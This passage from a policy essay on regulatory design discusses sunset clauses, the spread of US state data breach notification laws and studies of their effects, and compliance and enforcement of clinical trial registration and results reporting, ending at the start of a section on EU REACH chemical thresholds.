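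Critics reply that automatic expiry favours whoever gains from delay. Opponents of the chemical security programme could end it just by keeping the Senate from voting in time, whereas repealing it would have required a majority in both chambers. Supporters of a rule may also have to weaken it to get it renewed. Before an earlier renewal of the chemical programme, a committee chairman promised the U.S. House of Representatives that he would not let the process become "an excuse to water down regulatory requirements". Expiry dates also make it harder for companies to plan. Murray noted that a steady programme had let them plan their security budgets years ahead.

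Some sunset clauses let an agency decide whether to renew a rule. A 2025 executive order told federal energy regulators to add expiry dates to existing rules, with extensions of up to five years at a time. FERC set an expiry date of 5 December 2026 for various regulations and later withdrew part of that plan. It sent a revised rule to the White House in early November, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB* (2026). A single senator cannot block this kind of renewal, but an agency that is short of staff or dislikes a rule can let it expire without making a case for repeal.

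The critics' argument is stronger where a whole programme expires at once. A legislature can instead put expiry dates on a law's definitions, thresholds and test methods, which go out of date fastest, and leave the powers to inspect and collect reports in place. It can also require an evaluation a year before the expiry date, so that members have evidence when they vote. The date should fall when the legislature is sitting and has no funding deadline to meet. The chemical programme expired as senators left for their summer break, and the 2015 act expired on the last day of the government's financial year.

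### Drafting a trigger that is hard to game

1. List the firms covered when the law passes, and keep a firm on the list if it changes its legal form. Add new firms as they qualify.
2. State whether the target applies to each firm or to the group. If it applies to the group, consider exempting firms that met it from some of the later burden, so that early action pays.
3. Name an independent body to do the counting. Require firms to supply the data, and treat missing data as a failure to meet the target.
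4. Specify the test method and how to adjust the results if the method changes.
5. Set interim targets that demand a fair share of the work early, with a consequence for missing them.
6. Write the binding rule and its penalty before the voluntary period starts.
7. Bring the rule into force automatically on the date. A government that wants to stop it should have to publish its reasons and win a vote.
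8. Keep measuring after the deadline, and apply the rule if firms meet the target once and then slip back.

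## Letting one state go first: data breach notification

Until July 2003, most American companies that lost customers' personal data could choose whether to tell them. Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, reports that merchants rarely told customers and usually waited for them to complain about charges they had not made. In a 2002 survey of computer security professionals, 90% had detected breaches in the previous year, but only 34% had reported intrusions to law enforcement. The Investment Company Institute (2002), the trade association for mutual funds, quoted these figures in a letter opposing a duty to notify.

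A company that kept quiet about a breach avoided embarrassment, while its customers bore the risk of identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone's details to borrow or buy in their name. Skinner reports that victims typically took fourteen months to find out. One state ended the option of keeping quiet for companies across the country, without any action by Congress.

### California's law

In early April 2002 an attacker broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for all 265,000 state employees. The centre had left the server outside its firewall and had not installed a needed security update. The centre's staff found the breach during routine maintenance on 7 May, and the state employees learned of it on 21 May. The law firm Littler notes that the records included those of state legislators.

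Investigators had told the data centre to keep quiet while they worked, so its two weeks of silence after discovering the breach were not simply a cover-up. The breach had already gone undetected for a month, and a duty to notify does not directly shorten that longer delay.

Senator Steve Peace called a hearing for June and reworked an existing bill, SB 1386, to deal with the breach. Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002) records final votes of 78–0 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 25 September, less than six months after the attack, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

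California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) requires state agencies and any business that operates in California to tell California residents when they know or have reason to believe that an unauthorised person has acquired those residents' personal information. "Personal information" means a name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number with the code needed to use it. Notice must go out "without unreasonable delay", though the police can ask for more time. Customers harmed by a business's violation can sue for damages.

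The duty did not apply if both the name and the number were encrypted, or scrambled so that only someone with the key could read them. This gave companies a reason to encrypt their records without requiring them to. But the 2002 text did not define encryption, so a company could argue that a weak method was enough. Companies were also exempt even if the thief had stolen the key.

The Investment Company Institute had objected strongly to the bill in June. It predicted that notices would alarm people needlessly, cost millions of dollars and reward hackers with publicity. The final text dealt with several of its complaints.

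| Objection to the June draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|
| Companies would have to give notice if someone "may have" accessed data | Notice is due only if someone has acquired data, or the company reasonably believes so |
| An employee who opened the wrong file by mistake would count as a breach | Employees who obtain data in good faith for their employer's purposes are exempt, if no misuse follows |
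| One fund company would pay about $5 million in postage for each breach | If notice would cost over $250,000 or go to over 500,000 people, a company can use email, its website and statewide media |
| Publicity would get in the way of the police | Police can delay the notice |
| A company that never looks for breaches never has to report one | The duty still begins only when the company learns of the breach |

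The last objection was the most serious, and the legislature did not address it. Careful companies find more breaches and so have more to report. Any reporting duty that begins when a firm discovers a problem has this weakness unless another rule requires firms to monitor their systems.

### How the law spread

The institute also complained, correctly, that California would be exporting its policy to other states. FindLaw's *California Raises the Bar on Data Security and Privacy* explains that the law applied wherever a company kept its records. InformationWeek pointed out that most midsize and large American companies were likely to have customers in California. Skinner quotes a prediction that the law could create "a de facto national disclosure policy".

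California's law, though, required companies to notify only Californians. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, which sold personal information to businesses and government agencies, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained their records. No other state had such a law yet. Officials in other states demanded that ChoicePoint tell their residents too, and the company then wrote to about 110,000 more people.

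After the notices went out, politicians in other states could complain that Californians had been warned while their own voters, whose data the same criminals had taken, had not. They could copy California's short law without setting up an agency to run it. Large companies already had procedures for notifying Californians, so extending them to another state cost relatively little.

Other states moved quickly. Hamilton (2025) counts seven that passed their first breach law between 2009 and 2018, so the other 43 had acted within about six years of California's law taking effect. Alabama was the last, in 2018, according to Digital Watch's *IAPP updates US state breach notification resource as legal differences persist*, a summary of work by an association of privacy professionals.

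The law's spread from one state to fifty depended on California's size. National companies could not easily give up their Californian customers to avoid the law, but they might have found it easier to leave a smaller state. Norwegian firms, by contrast, could escape the boardroom quota by changing their legal form. The spread also depended on the public seeing the breach notices. If companies had only had to report breaches confidentially to a state office, people in other states might never have known that they lacked the same protection.

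### Why there is no federal law

Once many states had laws, companies had a reason to want a federal one. State laws differ on whether they cover paper records and whether a company must tell the state attorney general, as Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) reported. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) compared the state laws using 50 questions. States also keep changing their laws. Perkins Coie's *2025 Breach Notification Law Update* (2025) reports that California and New York have joined the states that require notice within 30 days, and that several federal agencies have added their own, different requirements.

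A company with customers in every state has to work out after each breach which definitions and deadlines apply. It would prefer a single federal law that preempts, or overrides, the state ones. California's SB 1386 had done this on a smaller scale by overriding city and county rules on the subject.

Congress has considered a national breach notification law many times. In July 2011 a House subcommittee approved a bill that would have replaced the laws of 46 states. Fagan and Canter, two lawyers who followed the bill, reported that the vote appeared to split along party lines. Even the Equifax breach of 2017, which exposed the records of about 147 million Americans, did not lead Congress to pass a general law. Some federal rules cover particular sectors, but state laws still cover everyone else.

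*Breach Notification Laws*, a guide on DataBreaches.net, explains the deadlock over a federal law. Large companies may support one if it overrides state laws, but not if it lets individuals sue. Opponents of such preemption do not want to lose stronger state laws. The privacy group EPIC argued against preemption before a House committee in 2009, saying that states were finding new ways to protect consumers. California did so in 2011, when it updated its law. The original law did not specify what a notice should contain, and a survey found that 28% of people who received one did not understand the possible consequences of the breach, according to *Simitian's Consumer Privacy Protection Bill Passed by Legislature*, from the Office of Senator Joe Simitian. EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011) reports that the new law set out the contents of a notice and required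 companies to alert the attorney general.

The spread of state laws also weakened the case for compromise. In 2005 a modest federal law would have given most Americans a right they lacked. Now that every state has a law, the same federal law would take rights away from some Americans. Consumer groups can therefore refuse a weak bill without leaving people unprotected, and it is now companies that need Congress to act.

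The latest attempt, the SECURE Data Act, follows the same lines. This House Republican bill on general privacy would override state laws on the matters it covers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says in its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* that a national law must include strong preemption to end a growing patchwork of state laws. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee considering the bill, said it would invalidate state laws, including those on breach notification. Fitzgerald (2026), testifying for EPIC, called weak rules combined with broad preemption worse than no federal privacy law at all. The bill had its hearing in June 2026 and does not appear to have passed since. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) lists it among 49 federal privacy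 bills as of September.

Congress can override some state laws and leave others in place. *Preemption and Privacy Law* (Linebaugh, 2025) lists ways to do this, such as naming the kinds of state law that survive or letting a federal agency decide. For breach notices, Congress could standardise the definitions and the form of the notice, which cause much of the paperwork, and let states set shorter deadlines. Companies would get only part of what they want, so they might not support it.

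### Did notification reduce identity theft?

A notice can reduce identity theft by letting the recipient cancel a card or check a credit record before a thief does much damage. The prospect of sending notices may also persuade companies to protect data better. Schneier explains this incentive in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, arguing that the laws make companies bear more of the true cost of a breach, which otherwise falls on other people.

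Because states passed their laws in different years, researchers could compare states that had just passed one with states that had not. Suppose complaints of identity theft rise by 10% in a state after it passes a law, and by 15% over the same period in states without one. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law reduced the growth in complaints by five percentage points. Economists call this a staggered-adoption design. It controls for fixed differences between states and for changes that affect the whole country, such as a new type of fraud.

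Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, applied this approach to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and at first found no statistically significant effect. Schneier reports that their early work, covering 2002 to 2007, found an average reduction of 2%. Using data up to 2009, Romanosky and colleagues (2011) estimated that the laws had reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

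The estimated effect deserves some caution because it grew from almost nothing to 6.1% as the researchers added data. It may also be too low. People who receive a notice may check their accounts, discover a theft and report it, which raises the number of complaints even if thefts are falling. California's law also helped people in states without one. ChoicePoint wrote to people in those states, and a company that improved its security to avoid notifying Californians protected its other customers too. This makes the laws look less effective than they were.

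According to Romanosky and colleagues, at most 35% of known identity theft cases came from breaches at companies, so notices could not have prevented most identity theft. The effect of a notice also depends largely on what people do after receiving it. In *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2011), a plain-language account of the research, Romanosky asks readers whether they checked their credit history, closed an account or did nothing.

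A later study by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari suggests that the details of a law matter more than whether a state has one. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* reproduces his summary. Kesari used complaints going back to 2000 and compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends before its law. Basic duties to tell consumers and rights to sue each had small effects. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches increased reports by about 4%.

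The last result gives some support to the old complaint that people who receive too many notification letters stop reading them. It could also mean only that more letters led more people to file reports. Either way, it is a reason to include a threshold of harm. But the company usually decides whether a breach is risky, and it has an interest in deciding that it is not. Requiring the company to send its reasoning to a regulator would let the regulator check that decision.

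### Australia before and after

Few people counted breaches in America before the laws, so American figures cannot show how many breaches companies used to keep to themselves. Australia provides a more direct measure, because reporting breaches to the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), was voluntary there until February 2018. Since then, any organisation covered by the Privacy Act has had to notify the OAIC and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2023* (2024) lists better security and accountability among the scheme's aims.

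The OAIC received 964 compulsory notifications in the year from April 2018, according to Maddocks' *OAIC releases Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month insights report*. Security Magazine's *A Fourth of Data Breaches Attributed to Human Error* reports that notifications had increased by 712% since the scheme began.

Breaches may have become more common, but not eight times as common in a year. Later figures also suggest that the duty caused the rise in notifications. The regulator received 1,112 notifications in 2024 and a record 1,205 in 2025, according to OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. Hacking remained a major problem for nearly seven years after the first full year of the duty, yet the 2025 total was only 25% higher than that year's. Most of the increase therefore came when reporting became compulsory.

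Organisations may have been hiding fewer than seven out of every eight serious breaches, because some may have told their customers without telling the regulator, and others may now report doubtful cases to be safe or look harder for breaches. Still, an official who judged the problem by voluntary reports before 2018 would have badly underestimated it. The size of the change also gives other regulators a rough idea of how much a voluntary count can miss.

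### Telling investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also report to their shareholders. In 2011 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these companies, issued guidance on how existing disclosure duties might apply to cyberattacks. The guidance created no new duty, so each company had to judge for itself whether investors needed to know about an attack.

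The SEC replaced much of that discretion with a rule in July 2023. A company must publish a notice within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to investors. It must also describe each year how it manages cyber risk. *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* (2026) adds that the US Attorney General can delay a notice on national security grounds.

Banks want the SEC to withdraw its requirement to disclose incidents. The American Bankers Association and four other groups asked for the change in May 2025, in SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). According to the petition, when the SEC proposed and adopted the rule, dissenting commissioners, Congress and businesses raised concerns that it was exceeding its authority and expertise. The banks' main practical objection is to premature disclosure. Attackers can learn from a public notice that a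 company is in trouble while it is still repairing its systems, and the banks already report incidents to their regulators in confidence.

American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* points out that relying on those confidential reports would mean regulators still learned of a serious attack promptly but investors did not.

The mutual fund industry made much the same argument in 2002, when it warned that publicity would help hackers and proposed telling the police instead of customers. The answer is still largely that police and regulators can investigate an attack, but customers cannot cancel their cards, or investors reconsider a share price, in response to a report they never see.

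The rule also gives some protection against disclosing too early. The four days run from the company's decision that an incident is material, which may come well after it discovers the attack. This helps a company that needs time to establish the facts more than one that quickly recognises a serious attack and then needs weeks to repair the damage. Delay on national security grounds will not cover most of those cases.

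The banks' proposal also suits banks better than other listed companies, many of which have no regulator that already receives confidential reports of attacks. CISA's unfinished rule on incident reporting would fill part of that gap.

In January 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked for comments on the agency's disclosure rules. SIFMA (2026) and other trade groups replied in April with a joint letter that, according to the *ABA Banking Journal*, asked the SEC to drop both the incident notices and the annual descriptions, or at least to bring its definition of an incident closer to the one bank regulators use. The SEC appears not to have proposed either change so far. A major proposal it published in November, described in WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026), concerns pay. If the SEC drops both requirements, listed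 companies will again decide under general disclosure principles whether to tell investors about an attack, much as they did after the 2011 guidance.

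## Starting with a private gatekeeper: clinical trial registration

State legislatures forced American companies to disclose data breaches, but the strongest early push for disclosure in medical research came from journal editors, who had no legal power over anyone. The editors were a private gatekeeper, a non-state body that can impose a condition because firms or researchers need something it controls. After they refused to publish unregistered trials, companies registered more trials in five months of 2005 than in the previous five years. Congress later imposed a wider duty, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, but by July 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fined anyone.

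### What a missing trial hides

Suppose researchers run ten trials of a drug that does nothing. In three of them, by chance, the recovery rate is higher on the drug than on a placebo, by 8, 6 and 4 percentage points. In the other seven, patients on the drug do the same or slightly worse, and the average difference across all ten trials is zero. If journals publish only the three favourable trials, a doctor who reads everything published will find an average benefit of 6 points and be wrong about the drug, even though every published figure is accurate.

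Registration means entering a trial in a public list, ideally before the first patient joins. The doctor could then see that ten trials had started and that seven were missing. She would not know their results, but she could work out that an average loss of only 2.6 points across those seven would cancel the apparent benefit.

A registry entry can also record what a trial will measure. Researchers who track 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, with a 5% chance of a false positive on each, have a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. If they named their main outcome in advance, readers can check whether that was the one that improved.

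Hiding a trial's results also wrongs the people who took part. Zarin, Ide and colleagues point out in *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials* that volunteers consent on the understanding that a study will add to medical knowledge. Later volunteers may come to harm if the people designing their trial do not know what earlier trials found.

### A federal law with a narrow reach

Congress first required trial registration in a law of 21 November 1997, according to a journal editorial quoted by Open Access News (2006). The law covered only trials that tested whether a treatment works for a serious or life-threatening condition and that were run under an application to the FDA to test a new drug. The National Library of Medicine opened the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000.

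Five years later the registry still held mostly government research. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) counted 11,025 trials of treatments in it on 20 May 2005. Federal agencies had registered 79% of them, companies 2,064, and universities, foundations and others 273. Nobody could calculate industry's exact compliance rate because nobody knew how many trials companies were running, but Zarin and colleagues, who worked at the library, called its compliance "improving but imperfect".

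Some companies also complied without revealing much. The law required them to name the treatment but did not specify how informative the name had to be. The library could reject a blank field, but it had little power to reject an uninformative name. Merck used a term such as "investigational drug" in 120 of its 132 drug and vaccine records. GlaxoSmithKline did this in about half of its records and Pfizer in 29%.

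In 2004 New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline over undisclosed trials of its antidepressant paroxetine. Zarin and colleagues write that concern about hidden safety problems with paroxetine and Merck's painkiller Vioxx had increased the public's desire for fuller information about research.

### The editors' deadline

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. According to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese registry, trials that began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2005 had to register first. Trials already under way had until 13 September that year to register.

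The editors would accept any registry that was run by a not-for-profit body, that anyone could search for free, and that collected a minimum set of facts. Only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified in 2004, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, so the private rule depended from the start on a public database that Congress had ordered for a narrower purpose.

Zarin and colleagues compared the registry as it stood on 20 May 2005 and on 11 October, four weeks after the deadline. Total registrations, including studies that only observe patients, rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. The table shows their counts for trials of treatments.

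| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | +13% |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | +129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | Almost 18 times as many |

A before-and-after count has no comparison group, and there were other pressures to register trials that year. Members of both houses of Congress introduced bills on access to clinical trials in 2005, and drug industry associations published a joint position on disclosure in January. But weekly registrations spiked just before and after 13 September, which fits the editors' deadline much better than it fits a bill that had not passed. Registrations in the Japanese registry also peaked that month, which American bills are unlikely to explain. Of the trials that companies added in the United States between the two counts, 45% did not involve an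 application to FDA and so were not covered by the 1997 law, compared with 4% in May.

The surge included a backlog, because sponsors also had to register trials that were already running. In Japan, new registrations then fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years. Counts taken around a deadline therefore overstate how many new registrations to expect in a normal year.

### Why the editors had leverage

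University researchers need publications to win jobs and grants, and companies use journal articles to persuade doctors. In *A Question of Quality*, Ganguli likewise concludes from the figures that publication is a powerful incentive to fill out paperwork, and that universities responded most. The editors also acted together, so an author turned away by one leading journal could not simply take the paper to another.

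Enforcement took the journals very little effort. An editor who finds no registration declines the paper, and journals decline most papers anyway. Even a paper the editor ignores goes unpublished. An agency that wants to fine someone, however, has to build a case and win it, and the offender escapes if the agency does nothing.

The editors' leverage also reached some trials with unfavorable results. A company does not know a trial's result when it begins, so if it hopes to publish, it has to register the trial at the start. If the drug then fails, the company can keep the results to itself, but the entry stays on the public list. This works only if journals refuse late registration, because otherwise a company can wait for the results and register only the successes.

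### Where the leverage ended

Many journals did accept trials that had registered late. In *When are clinical trials registered?*, Harriman and Patel (2016), who both worked for the publisher of the BMC series, examined 108 trials published in the series' journals in 2013 and found that only 31% had registered before enrolling patients. Practice seems to have improved since then. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a systematic review that found the share registered in advance rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013, and later studies that found shares of 59% among rheumatology trials and 69% among Swiss trials. These samples differ too much to show a precise trend, but even in the Swiss sample almost a third of trials registered late.

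The rule was also weaker outside the journals that made it. Many other journals say they follow the committee's recommendations. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined trial reports from November 2010 and found a registration number in 38 of 39 reports (97%) in the committee's own journals, compared with 50% in the other journals that followed its recommendations. Some of those trials were registered but their reports omitted the number, so the gap in registration itself was smaller. Still, an author with an unregistered trial could send it to many other journals.

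Editors had some success in improving the entries. They warned in 2005 that they would treat blank fields and uninformative terms as inadequate registration (ICMJE 2005). By October Merck had cut vague drug names from 91% of its records to under 1%. But companies left the main outcome blank in 24% of the trials they registered that summer. Pfizer filled it in for 99% of its new records and Novartis for 3%. Zarin and colleagues reviewed main outcome entries that the ten largest drug companies had filled in, and only 31% gave both a specific measure and the time at which researchers would take it. A vague entry such as "clinical response" lets a company decide later what counts as success.

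The editors could do nothing about a trial that nobody wanted to publish. A company testing a drug it might abandon, or a doctor running a small study for local use, lost nothing by not registering. The rule also didn't require anyone to report results. Under it, the doctor in the example of the ten trials would have learned that seven were missing but not what they had found.

### From registration to results

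Congress addressed both gaps in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Under the act and its later rule, the sponsor of a covered trial must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. The registry began accepting results in 2008, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

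The act came three years after the editors' announcement, and it is hard to say how much the editors contributed to it. But they did leave Congress with a registry that almost 2,000 organisations had learned to use, up from 667 before the deadline. The power industry was in a similar position in 2005, when an experienced body was ready to run mandatory standards.

ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the 2007 act does not cover most of them. Exempt studies include the earliest drug trials in people, trials of behavioural treatments, and studies that only observe patients.

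For ten years people disagreed about which trials the act covered, which made compliance almost impossible to measure. One study in 2012 found results for 22% of trials, and another in 2015 found that 13% had reported within a year, but both included trials that the act did not cover. In late 2016 the health department published a detailed rule, effective 18 January 2017, that defined the covered trials by criteria corresponding to fields in the registry. Anyone with a copy of the registry could then tell, for most trials, whether they were late.

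### How many sponsors complied

The first trial results under the new rule were due in January 2018. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019. They wrote software to apply the rule's criteria to every entry, and they excluded trials that had official permission to delay reporting or whose status was unclear. Of the 316,342 trials in the registry on 16 September 2019, 4,209 were due to have reported results.

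Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (41%) and at some point for 2,686 (64%). They had submitted none for the other 1,523. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. The median time from primary completion to reporting was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline, so many sponsors were reporting weeks late rather than not at all.

Companies did better at reporting on time than academic sponsors, who had responded so strongly to the editors. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for a company's trial as for one run by a university or another sponsor outside industry and the federal government. Sponsors with many registered trials also did much better than those with few. The federal government had the worst record, reporting 31% of its trials on time. But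 overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

These patterns help with a dispute about why sponsors fail to report results. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said in 2026 that companies were far too often suppressing unfavourable results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) attributes most lapses to missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility and sponsors that no longer exist. Wicks and Clissold are lawyers who write for the FDA Law Blog, so they see the problem from the sponsors' side. The better record of large, experienced sponsors supports their view, since those sponsors can afford staff to track deadlines. The overdue company trials that never report fit Makary's explanation better, although a company that has closed would also never report. Reminders may be enough for a sponsor that forgot, but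 a sponsor hiding a bad result needs a stronger reason to report it.

DeVito and colleagues counted only results posted on the registry, so some of the trials without registry results may have been published in journals. Their figures measure compliance with the law rather than the total amount of missing evidence.

### Warnings without fines

FDA set out its procedure for fines in 2020, thirteen years after the act. It first sends a warning letter, the "pre-notice". After 30 days it reviews the record again, and if the results are still missing it can issue a notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. FDA considers a fine only after that. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) gives the maximum as $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day. *Evaluating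 the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres, gives the daily amount as $14,724 after inflation. At that rate, a year of fines for a single trial would exceed $5 million.

The first notice went to Acceleron Pharma on 27 April 2021. The company had ignored an earlier warning to check its records and submit its results, according to *I Know There Was Something I Forgot to Do*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. By July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight notices, two of them to individual doctors, and no fines. DeVito and colleagues had estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

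Pre-notices are more common but still rare. Wicks and Clissold count 232 between 2013 and April 2026. On 30 March 2026, FDA took a broader but milder step by sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October.

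The newest official figure came with the March reminders, when FDA (2026) reported finding no results for 29.6% of the trials it considered highly likely to be covered. DeVito and colleagues had found none for 36% in 2019, so reporting may have improved. But the comparison is uncertain because, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes, FDA did not disclose the period it examined. FDA's announcement also did not give the share of trials that reported on time.

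### Why FDA prefers to warn

In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who still did not comply. FDA (2024) refused both requests in a letter that defends in unusual detail its reliance on warnings for enforcement.

A fine is slow and expensive to impose. FDA has to prove the violation, with witnesses if necessary, and the sponsor can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal to a departmental board, and the sponsor can then go to a federal court. Even sending a pre-notice takes work, because staff have to read confidential files to confirm that the duty applies to a trial. The same staff budget also pays for other work, such as assessing inspection reports on how researchers run trials.

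FDA also argues that warnings work. All five sponsors that had received a notice of noncompliance by December 2023 had resolved the matter, and its inspectors had found few violations in more than 430 inspections since 2017. FDA adds that, for approved drugs, doctors can already read labels and published reviews based on far more data than a registry summary contains.

The last argument is reasonable for approved drugs, and FDA says it gives priority to trials of unapproved ones. The inspection record is less persuasive given FDA's finding that nearly 30% of trials had no results. The inspected sponsors may be more careful than sponsors in the registry as a whole.

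FDA's warnings get results from the few sponsors it contacts but give the rest little reason to report on time. If a sponsor can wait for a letter, report within 30 days and pay nothing, its real deadline is whenever FDA writes to it, and for most late trials FDA has never sent a formal warning. Even if FDA always fined sponsors who ignored a notice of noncompliance, this would not change, because a sponsor could still avoid the fine by complying at the warning stage.

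### The European Union

Europe had a similar duty and similar compliance. The European Commission required sponsors to post results on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months of a trial's completion, with a final compliance date of 21 December 2016. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that 49.5% of the 7,274 trials studied had complied. As in the United States, compliance was higher among companies and among sponsors with many trials.

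The European figure was lower than the American 64%, but this does not show that American enforcement worked better. The European duty covered trials going back to 2004, and old trials are harder to report because staff have left and records have moved.

GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has launched enforcement measures, which campaigners described as unexpectedly swift. By then, the deadline that Goldacre and colleagues studied was almost ten years old.

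### Telling a duty on paper from one that firms meet

Few sponsors complied with the 2007 act, and no one could have predicted that from its wording. A drafter can better predict compliance by asking who will see that a report is late, who has to act on it, and what the sponsor will lose by the delay.

Anyone should be able to see which reports are late without waiting for an investigation. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a list published by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, names each overdue trial and its sponsor. The institute, which was still updating the list in November 2026, says that FDA does not publicly track compliance. The list is possible because the American rule bases coverage on fields that are mostly public and holds sponsors liable for what their own entries show. A company therefore cannot excuse a late report by saying that it forgot to correct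 a date. But the registry keeps one field secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders have to leave out any trial where that field decides whether the duty applies. A statute could require the registry to publish the list every week, so that the count no longer depends on academics who ask visitors to their website for funding.

Publicity alone has limits. DeVito and colleagues had been publishing compliance data for over a year when they found that on-time reporting had stopped improving. FDA began publishing its pre-notices in December 2023 and hopes this will encourage sponsors to comply. A small company that has dropped the drug probably won't care about appearing on such a list, though a university may.

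A binding rule needs a named enforcer with enough staff. In the United States the National Library of Medicine runs the registry, FDA can impose fines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for many of the trials. A federal audit in 2022 found that NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded met the reporting requirements. NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about possible violations to the organisations it funds. As with EPA's missed deadlines under the chemicals law, the legal duty did not come with the staff to carry it out.

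A penalty that an agency regularly imposes is more useful than a larger one that it keeps in reserve. The American fine can reach millions of dollars, and the procedure that protects sponsors from such a large fine also makes it too expensive to impose. A fixed late fee of a few thousand dollars, charged automatically unless the sponsor shows that the trial is exempt or has permission to delay, would frighten sponsors less, but they would be much more likely to have to pay it. Regular fees would also show sponsors that someone is checking. Legislators would have to provide a quick way to contest mistakes, because software cannot yet reliably identify every covered trial.

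Governments can also copy the editors by making compliance a condition of something sponsors want. The 2007 act already requires a certificate of compliance with certain applications to FDA, and a funder such as NIH can hold back grants. Officials can then refuse an incomplete application instead of pursuing the sponsor afterwards. This would still miss a company that abandons a drug and applies for nothing, and the journal editors could not reach such sponsors either. For those trials, the state needs a penalty that applies even if the sponsor wants nothing further.

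## Setting thresholds and phasing in duties: European chemicals law

FDA has to pursue each sponsor that fails to post its trial results, and it seldom does. Under European chemicals law, a company that delays its paperwork loses sales. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, forbids a company to make or import a tonne or more of a chemical a year until it has registered the chemical. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide where to set the threshold and how soon companies must comply.

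### What a threshold has to do

A threshold should bring most of the risk under the law and exempt firms that cannot afford to comply. Firms should be able to tell in advance whether the duty applies to them, and should find it hard to cheat. These aims conflict because the numbers that are easiest to know in advance, such as sales or weight, are often only loosely related to risk.

REACH counts the tonnes of each chemical that each manufacturer or importer handles in a year. A company can read that figure from its own records, and an inspector can check it. The European Parliament and Council chose volume because it indicates how much people and the environment may be exposed. They also wanted the duty to fall on companies handling enough of a chemical to carry the cost. If a set of tests had a fixed cost of €100,000, for example, it would cost a company making 1,000 tonnes a year 10 cents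 per kilogram of one year's output, compared with €100 per kilogram for a company making one tonne.

Tonnage does not measure how toxic a chemical is. If one chemical is 10,000 times as toxic as another, 800 kg of it could do as much harm as 8,000 tonnes of the other. Under a pure tonnage rule, the company with 8,000 tonnes would have to submit the fullest set of data, and the company with 800 kg none.

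### No data, no market

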